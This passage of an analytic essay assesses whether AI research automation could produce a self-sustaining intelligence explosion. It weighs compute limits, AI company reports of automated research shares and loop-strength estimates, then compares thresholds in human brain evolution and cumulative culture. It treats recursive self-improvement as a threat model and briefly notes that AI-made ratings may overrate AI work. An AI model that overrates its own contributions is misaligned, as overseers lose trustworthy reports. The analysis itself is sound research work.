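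Another estimate changed one assumption, which was that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, not just any computing power. Frontier models have grown so quickly that experiments of that size have become more expensive relative to wages. This estimate put σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional AI researchers would be useless without additional large experiments.

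These results are about as far apart as they could be, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second estimate also adjusts for training computing, from which they calculated the research figure, so it deserves less weight than the first, even if the idea behind it is more realistic.

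The idea undercuts a popular reply to the computing objection, which is that better software lets a fixed stock of computers run more tests. Whitfill and Wu observe that better software also makes the frontier model more powerful for the same money. If a useful test has to be a fixed fraction of the frontier model's size, the number of useful tests doesn't change.

Whether useful tests need to be that large is partly an empirical question. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), working with a team at the University of Chicago, reports that the algorithmic advances that most improve models at large scale also take the most computing power to find and check. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a related estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest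 models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a limit set by the available computers. But they also offer an explanation of the pattern that doesn't imply such a limit. Companies expected to have more computers every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well on more computers. Researchers with a fixed number of computers might have looked for a different kind of algorithm, and we don't know what they would have found.

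Forethought expects AI researchers to get more out of each experiment by catching bugs in advance, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping them as soon as the result is clear. *TasteVal* (October 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 research problems with limited experiments and varied how much the model thought. In one version of the test, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (word fragments) or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would abandon a run. The gains from its research rose with the amount of thinking. However, thinking also uses computing power, so this method shifts some of the computing from experiments to thinking rather than eliminating it.

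Another reply to low ceilings is that it would be an odd coincidence if the benefit of extra thinking began to run out at about the level of OpenAI's present staff. In the row with a ρ of −0.4, a company with OpenAI's computers but staff who thought ten times more slowly would do research about four times slower than OpenAI, whereas staff who thought ten times faster would speed research up only 2.4 times. The coincidence is less odd than it looks, though, because companies choose how much to spend on each input, and a sensible company wouldn't buy more computers than its researchers could use. The thought experiment is a decent argument against ceilings of 2 or 6, but a weak one against a ceiling of 30.

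In practice, the supply of computing power will grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in money to buy more of them. The computing objection is strongest against an explosion that takes weeks, because nobody can build many chips in that time, and it weakens the longer the process takes.

Data could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data, from better filtering of web text to expensive examples for later training. Filtering seems to be a one-time gain. AI systems might be able to produce the examples for later training themselves, which would make data less of an obstacle.

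### What AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, has the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

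Self-reported figures are smaller. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An influential METR study in early 2025 had found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

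Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Before each release, Anthropic asks the new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The task is real research work, but unlike most research, it has a fixed target and an automatic score.

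In a more ambitious experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

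Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session had turned out compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. The improvement matters, but the percentages themselves mean little because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, and good decisions would be harder to beat.

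Outsiders were sceptical of the broader claims. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's account along with a lot of sincere belief. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thought shortages of data and computing power stood in the way.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, estimating that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so any tendency to overrate AI work would inflate the estimate. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be hard to explain by bias alone, unless the bias itself changed.

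OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work. According to the news site Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. In the September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam sees no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks. Both could be right, since a company can use agents far more for coding without the agents getting better at research.

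The most direct outside test is a small one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026). It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two then-unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit the company data, in which AI is strong at carrying out research and weaker at judging which research is worth doing.

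Anthropic's report on the abilities and risks of Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that could be attributed to AI. The company credited Claude with leading a quarter of its AI research at about the same time, and the two findings are compatible.

### Why a large automated share can go with a low k

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 80 on coding and 20 on deciding what to try and whether to believe the results. AI takes over all the coding, and people still do the rest. If the AI codes ten times as fast as a person, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours. If it codes a hundred times as fast, the project takes 20.8 hours, and even instant coding couldn't bring the total below the 20 hours of human work.

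| Speed of the AI at coding | Hours for the project | Overall speed-up | Effect on research speed of a 1% faster AI | r needed to sustain the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 100 | 1 | 0.80% | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 28 | 3.6 | 0.29% | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 4.8 | 0.04% | 26 |

AI does 80% of the original work in every row. The fourth column is α from earlier, and a loop sustains itself only if α times r exceeds 1. As AI gets better at coding, further improvements in coding help less, because coding takes up a shrinking share of the remaining time. A company could therefore correctly report that AI does 80% of its work while k, the number of further improvements each improvement leads to, was falling towards zero.

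AI would save more time by taking over more of the work. If the AI that codes ten times as fast as a person also took over half of the human hours, the project would take 9 + 10 = 19 hours instead of 28, a bigger gain than a tenfold improvement in coding speed would bring.

If Claude handled 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic would not expect a doubling from that, let alone a runaway process.

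The example assumes that people can't compensate for slow decisions by doing more of something else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a more general ceiling on the speed-up from unlimited computing power,

1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

where s is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ now measures how far one task can replace another. With a σ of zero and 80% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 5, as in the example. With a σ of 0.5 it is 25, because a researcher with endless free coding can try ten ideas instead of agonising over which one to choose. The ceiling remains finite whenever σ is below 1 and people keep some of the tasks.

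Anthropic anticipates much of this objection, arguing that AI rarely advances through flashes of inspiration and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If setting the direction takes only a few per cent of the work, handing over the rest could bring a gain of up to 20 times when people keep 5% of the work, and up to 100 times when they keep 1%. Anthropic also says that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration". That does not follow. A 20-fold gain would be astonishing, but it would stop there unless people kept handing over more of the work.

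Software can also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up progress on one part of a system until another part limits the whole system. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Parts whose results are easy to check, such as the speed of a program, will probably improve before those that are harder to check, such as a new model design. For months, a growth spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

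### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to test whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input. They multiply three quantities, and the self-improvement loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To measure how software gains affect the models' ability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and find that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They have almost no direct evidence of how much each additional point raises research effort, so they calculate how large the increase would have to be for the loop to just sustain itself. The answer is about 15% per point. A 1% gain in software efficiency would then raise research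 effort by about 1% (0.065 × 15%), which, with r at 1, would in time lead to another 1% gain in efficiency.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would be at the threshold only if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. That comes to about 9% a point, which puts the loop at 0.56 of the strength it needs. If 0.56 is treated as k, one improvement has a total effect of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 improvements. AI would already more than double the long-run value of human researchers' discoveries, but it couldn't continue the research alone.

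The result depends heavily on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. The tenfold estimate would raise r from 1 to about 2.1. They also note that a gain in staff productivity overstates the gain in research effort, because research needs more than labour. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. The following table repeats the calculation with these alternatives, and with the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey.

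| Reported gain over 16 points | Share of research effort it applies to | Loop strength if software improves 3-fold a year | If 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | all | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 times | one third | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2 times | all | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2 times | one third | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Only one of the eight combinations exceeds 1, and it uses the most generous value for every input. The more cautious combinations seem more likely, because people tend to overestimate their own gains and computing power takes a large share of the budget. On this evidence, the loop is probably well below the threshold.

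The value of a point may now be higher than 9%, which is an average since early 2025. AI systems were of little use in research for the first part of that period. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold even with r at 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, and compare the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which helped researchers a lot, with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped them. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

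Better data would narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest a cheap survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover. This would test the value of σ directly, but only a company with frontier-scale computers could check whether the discoveries still worked at full scale.

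The most telling test would compare successive AI systems as researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses the term "recursive gain" for cases where an AI system helps to build a successor that needs less work to make a similar improvement, or achieves more with the same resources, and looks for such gains across a series of systems. A company could give three successive models the same research problem, computers and human help, and measure how much each one improves the software. It would also need to record how much each model contributed to building the next, because a better successor built by people alone would not be evidence of a self-improvement loop.

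## What changed in human brains

Our ancestors came to dominate the planet without doing research to improve their own brains, so they are the main evidence that some other threshold might exist. The simplest proposal is a threshold in individual intelligence. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains but about a quarter of the size, and that human brains have no extra module for being very smart. It adds that nobody could tell just by looking at the brains which species would walk on the moon. On this view, primate brains changed smoothly and crossed a critical threshold along the way.

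Biologists and archaeologists can test much of this. If it is right, human brains should be built like those of other primates, people should be much better than apes at solving problems on their own, and new behaviour should have appeared soon after brains reached the critical size.

### Brain volumes

Fossil skulls show roughly how large a brain was. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the averages below. For comparison, a chimpanzee's brain averages 405 ml.

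| Species | Approximate dates (years ago) | Mean brain volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
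| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | before 12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 | over 500 |

A modern human brain is about 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, so "about four" is a little high. The growth was also spread out over time. The largest step in our lineage, from *Homo ergaster* to *Homo heidelbergensis*, was an increase of about 50% over roughly a million years.

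Researchers disagree about whether brain size increased in jumps. Tattersall and colleagues think most increases coincided with the arrival of a new species, and see no consistent growth in Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, also found long pauses. In his analysis, brain size changed little until 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. The typical change per generation was about what biologists measure in living species, so even the growth phases didn't require an unusual kind of evolution.

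Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a different view from 285 fossil brain volumes. After allowing for body size, they found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the more recent ones. The appearance of new species had no detectable effect of its own. The result is fairly robust, because they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data with different plausible dates, body weights and family trees. Some of the disagreement probably comes from classification, because if a researcher splits one gradually changing species into two, the trend becomes a jump between species. Tattersall and colleagues think their field recognises too few species.

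The argument for a threshold already assumes a smooth path, so gradual brain growth doesn't count against it. Yudkowsky even takes the pace of the later stages as a sign that further gains in intelligence weren't exponentially harder for evolution to find. But the argument also requires an abrupt change in what the brains could do, and stone tools show little sign of one. Australopiths, whose brains were about the size of an ape's, made the first stone tools more than 2.6 million years ago, and their brains didn't grow in response. Handaxes appeared between 1.8 and 1.6 million years ago, and for a long time afterwards toolmakers did little more than refine them.

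Brains and behaviour match best in *Homo heidelbergensis*, since the first throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters date from its time. This supports a link between brain size and ability, but the species lasted some 400,000 years, so the finds needn't mark a sudden change. *Homo floresiensis* is also an exception to the link. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, this metre-tall species, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml.

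### Neuron counts

A brain's volume is a poor guide to how many neurons it contains. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist, helped develop a method that turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei so that researchers can count the neurons. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times larger, because its neurons are also bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only about 11 times larger.

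Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, used the relationship between brain weight and neuron count in other primates to predict that a 1.5 kg primate brain should contain 93 billion neurons. Her group had counted 86 billion in human brains of that weight. A rodent brain of the same weight would have about 12 billion. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with a remarkable number of neurons packed in the usual primate way.

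In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel put the chimpanzee's brain at 28 billion neurons, about a third of the human figure. She calculated that number from the rule relating brain size to neuron number in primates, rather than counting neurons. The rule does seem to hold for gorillas and orangutans, according to Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*. Similar calculations for extinct species, based on skull volumes, give 27 to 35 billion neurons for australopiths, 62 billion for *Homo erectus* and 76 to 90 billion for *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals.

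The well-known estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from the brains of four men, and that such a small sample is compatible with an average of 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found, of five elderly women, reported an average of 67 billion. The primate rule predicts about 80 billion for brains of the women's average weight. If the chimpanzee figure is right, the two studies together are consistent with humans having 2.2 to 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

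None of this suggests that humans have a surplus of neurons. If anything, the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain involved in much of thinking, has fewer than the 2009 rule predicted. Herculano-Houzel expected 25 billion and reports 16 billion, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10, 17 and 21 billion. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a later paper from her group, found that the human ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the brain is normal for a primate, and not the highest.

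The cell counts therefore support the claim that human brains contain nothing radically new, but they can't settle it because they don't show how the neurons connect. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that reorganisation mattered at least as much as size. One candidate for such reorganisation is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives old measurements that put it at nearly 30% of the neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex) in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel replies that modern measurements have overturned the idea that the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large, though particular regions within it may still have grown.

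Food might explain why other apes didn't evolve brains as large as ours. Neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion, so a human brain uses about 516, or a quarter of the body's energy. An ancestor with a brain the size of an orangutan's would have needed another 360 kilocalories a day to support a modern human's neurons. Herculano-Houzel doubts that apes could easily get that much more from their diet, and she favours the idea that cooking made the extra energy available. If so, our ancestors' brains had been limited partly by diet, and could grow without any new principle of thought.

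Herculano-Houzel allows that three times as many neurons might make such a large difference, because neurons work in combination, so ability could rise much faster than their number and even show a "thresholding effect" at some critical point. But she also notes that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons and have not transformed the world as humans have. The threefold increase would therefore have to matter far more from apes to humans than from baboons to gorillas. That is possible, and a threshold would produce this pattern, but nobody has found the critical point or explained why it should lie between apes and humans.

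### Children and apes on the same tests

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues directly compared the minds of chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children by giving them the same set of tests. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that the set had 16 tasks, some about the physical world and some about dealing with others, and that no earlier study in comparative psychology had tested as many great apes.

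The chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, did about as well as the children on the physical tasks, but the children did better than both ape species on most of the social tasks. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Herrmann and colleagues saw no support in these results for the hypothesis that humans simply have greater general intelligence. If that were so, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

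This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold in individual intelligence. A child of two and a half already has a much larger brain than an adult chimpanzee, yet the children were not clearly better at reasoning about objects. They were better at learning from and communicating with other people.

The comparison also has a serious weakness because it sets young children against apes four times their age. Human brains mature slowly, so a large difference in physical reasoning could appear later. Testing older children would not solve this, because their good scores could reflect years of teaching by other people. The study can therefore rule out a large general advantage present from early childhood, but not one that emerges with age.

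The social result also needs some caution, because children have the advantage of dealing with an experimenter of their own species. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees look towards the place where another individual wrongly believes an object is hidden. This suggests that chimpanzees have some grasp of false beliefs, so the difference between the species may be one of degree.

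Other animals have since taken the tests, and their results give little support to a simple link between brain size and score. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens, whose brains are far smaller, also did about as well as great apes. Either extra neurons matter less than people assume, or the tests are too easy to show their effect. The second explanation seems quite likely, since a test that can't distinguish baboons from chimpanzees may also miss real differences between chimpanzees and people.

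### Recursion and the single mutation

The threshold might have been a new mental ability rather than a larger brain. In a 2002 paper, Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion might be the only part of language that is unique to humans. Recursion lets a speaker put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, as in "Anna thinks that Ben knows that Clara left", and in principle this nesting has no limit.

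Chomsky's later work reduces recursion to a single operation, Merge. It combines two units, such as "old" and "house", into a new unit, which can then combine with "the". Robert Berwick and Chomsky argued in 2016 that a single mutation produced Merge. They reasoned that a creature either has Merge or doesn't, so no halfway stage could have existed. They also thought there had been too little time for several mutations to spread between the appearance of anatomically modern humans and their departure from Africa. The mutation would have helped its first carrier think, even with nobody to talk to. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* also argues that language is distinct from communication, and that the evolution of communication can't explain how syntax works.

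If Berwick and Chomsky are right, our ancestors acquired one missing part that made the rest of their minds far more powerful. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions for the sake of argument and calculated how likely this was. They considered separately how often a mutation with a given benefit arises and how likely it is to then spread to everyone.

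They measure the benefit with s, the proportion by which the mutation raises a carrier's expected number of surviving children. An s of 1 means twice as many. In their model, the chance that a helpful mutation has a benefit of at least s is about e^(−30s), and the chance that one carrier's mutation eventually spreads to everyone is about 1 − e^(−2s/(2+s)). For three sizes of benefit, these formulas give:

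| Benefit (s) | Chance that a helpful mutation is at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation with a very large benefit would have spread easily but would almost never arise, while mutations with small benefits arise all the time and usually die out. When de Boer and colleagues simulated a population that needed a total benefit of 1, it reached that total through fairly few mutations, nearly always including at least one with a benefit between 0.1 and 0.4. Several mutations can also spread at the same time, so limited time does not rule out more than one.

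The figure of 30 in the first formula is based on experiments on viruses, because nobody has comparable data for humans. De Boer and colleagues chose a value that favors large mutations more than the virus data do. The more important assumption is that Merge brought an enormous benefit immediately. If the first person with Merge had only 10% more surviving children, the mutation would be unusual but not extremely improbable, and its effects on society could have come much later. So the calculation removes the evolutionary argument for preferring a single-mutation theory, though it doesn't rule out every such theory.

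It does not rule out a threshold either, since several mutations could each have helped a little until the last one made full recursion possible. De Boer and colleagues allow that Merge could rest on many mutations, though Berwick and Chomsky treat it as indivisible. In *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, Martins and Boeckx (2019) dispute the inference that an indivisible operation must have appeared suddenly, which they call the "no half-Merge fallacy" in their subtitle. They also doubt the archaeological account used to support a sudden origin, in which symbolic behaviour increased rapidly around 100,000 years ago.

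### The long delay

About 300,000 years ago, two people at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco had brains of 1,375 and 1,467 ml, larger than today's average. Researchers dispute whether they belonged to our species, but a *Homo sapiens* skull from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, held a brain of around 1,450 ml. If brain size was the critical cause, its best-known effects appeared long after brains reached modern size.

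| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since Jebel Irhoud that had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Brains of modern size at Jebel Irhoud | 300,000 | 0% |
| *Homo sapiens* at Herto | 160,000 | 47% |
| Symbolic behaviour, on Tattersall and colleagues' account | 100,000 | 67% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 96% |
| Writing | 5,000 | 98% |
| Steam-powered industry | 250 | 99.9% |

Roughly 10,000 generations lived between Jebel Irhoud and the first farms. Since the Ice Age, the average human brain has shrunk by about 11%, from 1,499 to 1,330 ml, while technology has advanced faster than ever. The brains of those generations were therefore certainly not growing towards some final size that made farming possible.

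The decisive change in human brains may have been in wiring, which skulls don't show, and may have come after the change in size. One sign of such a change would be a sudden burst of modern behaviour, such as art, ornaments and more varied tools. Archaeologists used to think this had happened in Europe around 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. *The revolution that wasn't*, a 2000 paper by Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, showed that many of these behaviours had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different places and times. The apparent revolution in Europe was largely the arrival of people who already behaved this way.

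Later finds have mostly strengthened their case. Blombos Cave in South Africa yielded engraved ochre (an iron-rich pigment) more than 70,000 years old. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, archaeologists found pigment and obsidian that had been brought from tens of kilometres away roughly 300,000 years ago. But pigment doesn't prove symbolic thought, since people can also use ochre for practical purposes such as making glue. The gaps in time between sites are also long enough that a fairly quick change could have happened within one. The evidence now favours gradual, patchy development but doesn't rule out a faster step along the way.

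Tattersall and colleagues still favour a sudden change, around or somewhat before 100,000 years ago, but they don't attribute it to a new mutation at that moment. They propose that the origin of *Homo sapiens* reorganised the brain and left it ready for language, and that people only later discovered what it could do, much as the ancestors of birds had feathers long before they flew. In their view, the invention of language triggered the change and was the last step across the threshold. They also suggest that brains shrank because thinking in symbols needs less tissue, an interesting guess that nobody has tested properly.

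A late change in the brain can't explain farming or writing. People from every part of the world can learn any language, and children whose ancestors never farmed can become engineers. Any brain change required for such learning therefore almost certainly occurred before modern humans spread across the world, tens of thousands of years before farming began.

### What brain evidence can explain

The growth of the brain probably explains why a human child can learn algebra and a chimpanzee can't. This growth may not have required any new kind of neuron or brain region, so a modest quantitative change could have made a large difference to what an individual can learn. That part of the threshold argument remains plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that ability rose abruptly at some critical brain size. The tests on children and apes also give some reason to think that the early human advantage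 was mainly in learning from others.

Brains alone can't explain when farming, writing and travel to the moon began. A person with a modern brain in Africa 150,000 years ago had none of the three, and an observer could not have predicted them from that person's neurons. Something outside the individual brain also had to change, and the leading candidate is the knowledge that people pass on and add to. If our ancestors did cross a threshold in individual intelligence, the effect was at most a slight increase in the rate of progress, which took hundreds of thousands of years to transform the world.

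## How accumulated culture can cross a threshold

Almost nobody could invent a bow, a fishing net or a sewn canoe from nothing. People can make them because earlier generations worked out most of the method and passed it on. According to the main alternative to the brain-based account, human abilities began to grow rapidly when groups started gaining knowledge faster than they lost it. Before that, each generation learned or reinvented roughly what its parents knew. Afterwards, knowledge accumulated even though brains stayed much the same.

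This build-up is called cumulative culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) notes that some researchers use the term more loosely, for any culture in which people build on what others devised earlier. The psychologist Michael Tomasello likened the process to a ratchet, which moves forward and doesn't slip back. He thought human culture accumulates this way because people copy one another so accurately.

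### How long a skill survives

Suppose someone invents a way of making rope and teaches it to one child, who later teaches another, and so on. Transmission fidelity, p, is the probability that a learner copies the skill correctly. The inventor has the skill, the next person has it with probability p, and the one after that with probability p². The expected number of people who ever have it is therefore 1 + p + p² + …, or 1/(1 − p). The same sum gave the total effect of one improvement in a research loop below its threshold.

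| Fidelity (p) | Expected number of people in the chain | Time, with 25-year generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 250 years |
| 0.95 | 20 | 500 years |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,500 years |

The difference between 0.90 and 0.99 is hard to notice in a single lesson, but it makes the skill last ten times as long on average. That gives people more time to improve the skill or combine it with another. Still, the table shows no threshold. The expected length rises smoothly, and every chain eventually breaks unless copying is perfect.

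A skill's spread can have a threshold when several people try to learn it from each person who has it. If n people try and each succeeds with probability p, each carrier of the skill produces np new carriers on average. The skill dies out if np is below 1. If np is above 1, it can spread until everyone who could learn it has done so. The threshold value of p is 0.5 with two learners per carrier and 0.2 with five, so a group can make up for poor copying by having more learners.

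Luck still matters just above the threshold. With two learners per carrier and a fidelity of 0.55, np is 1.1, but about two thirds of new skills die out, usually while only a few people know them. At a fidelity of 0.9, about 1% die out.

Complicated skills are harder for a culture to keep. If a learner gets each step right with probability 0.95, the chance of copying a technique with m steps is 0.95^m. If each person who knows the technique teaches two learners, a technique of 13 steps can spread but one of 14 steps can't. The limit is 6 steps if the fidelity per step is 0.90, and 68 if it is 0.99. Each technique therefore has a sharp threshold, but the limit on how complicated techniques can become rises smoothly with fidelity. An abrupt change in the whole culture requires something else, such as new techniques that make it easier to find or teach further ones.

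### Simulated cultures

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how cultures grow or fail to grow. Each simulated group started with two of the ten simple traits, such as skills, that it could invent from scratch. At each step, the group either invented another of the ten, combined two traits it already had, modified one, or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to be lost. Each run lasted 5,000 steps, and they varied the probabilities of the four events between runs.

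When more than half of the events were losses, some groups had periods with no culture. At a loss rate of 0.5, a little culture could build up, and at 0.4 the number, complexity and usefulness of traits were all much higher. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture, the rate of combination 30%, and the rate of modification about 10%. The rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

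The threshold is near a loss rate of 0.5 largely because of the simulation's rules, so that value is not a finding about human culture. With a loss rate of 0.4, up to six events in ten add a trait and four remove one, so the group can gain about 1,000 traits over a run. With a loss rate of 0.6, the group loses traits faster than it gains them.

The simulations are more informative about which kinds of gain last. In one set of runs with a loss rate of 0.4, combination and modification together made up 0.3 of events, and the number of traits levelled off. In another set with the same loss rate, they made up 0.5 of events, and the number of traits grew exponentially, assuming that groups with more traits also go through events faster. Invention from scratch couldn't compensate in the first set because it soon runs out of simple traits. For growth to continue, people have to improve and recombine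 what they know faster than they forget it.

The simulations also do not model fidelity directly. Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a stand-in, because earlier work by Enquist and colleagues found that a trait's lifetime rose exponentially with fidelity. They also noted that nobody had measured typical fidelity in any species. Laboratory experiments give their argument some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, reports that groups are more likely to build up improvements when they can use teaching or language.

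*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) uses simulations in which brains and learning evolve together to explain why other species haven't evolved more accurate copying, despite its value. When most individuals already learned from others, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity passed 0.85. When most started out learning alone, which is more plausible, fidelity had to be nearly perfect, because individuals gain little by evolving to learn from others who know nothing useful. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions may exaggerate the difficulty. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work in which Denton and colleagues propose several barriers instead of one. If they are right, our ancestors may have crossed several thresholds.

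### Population size and skill

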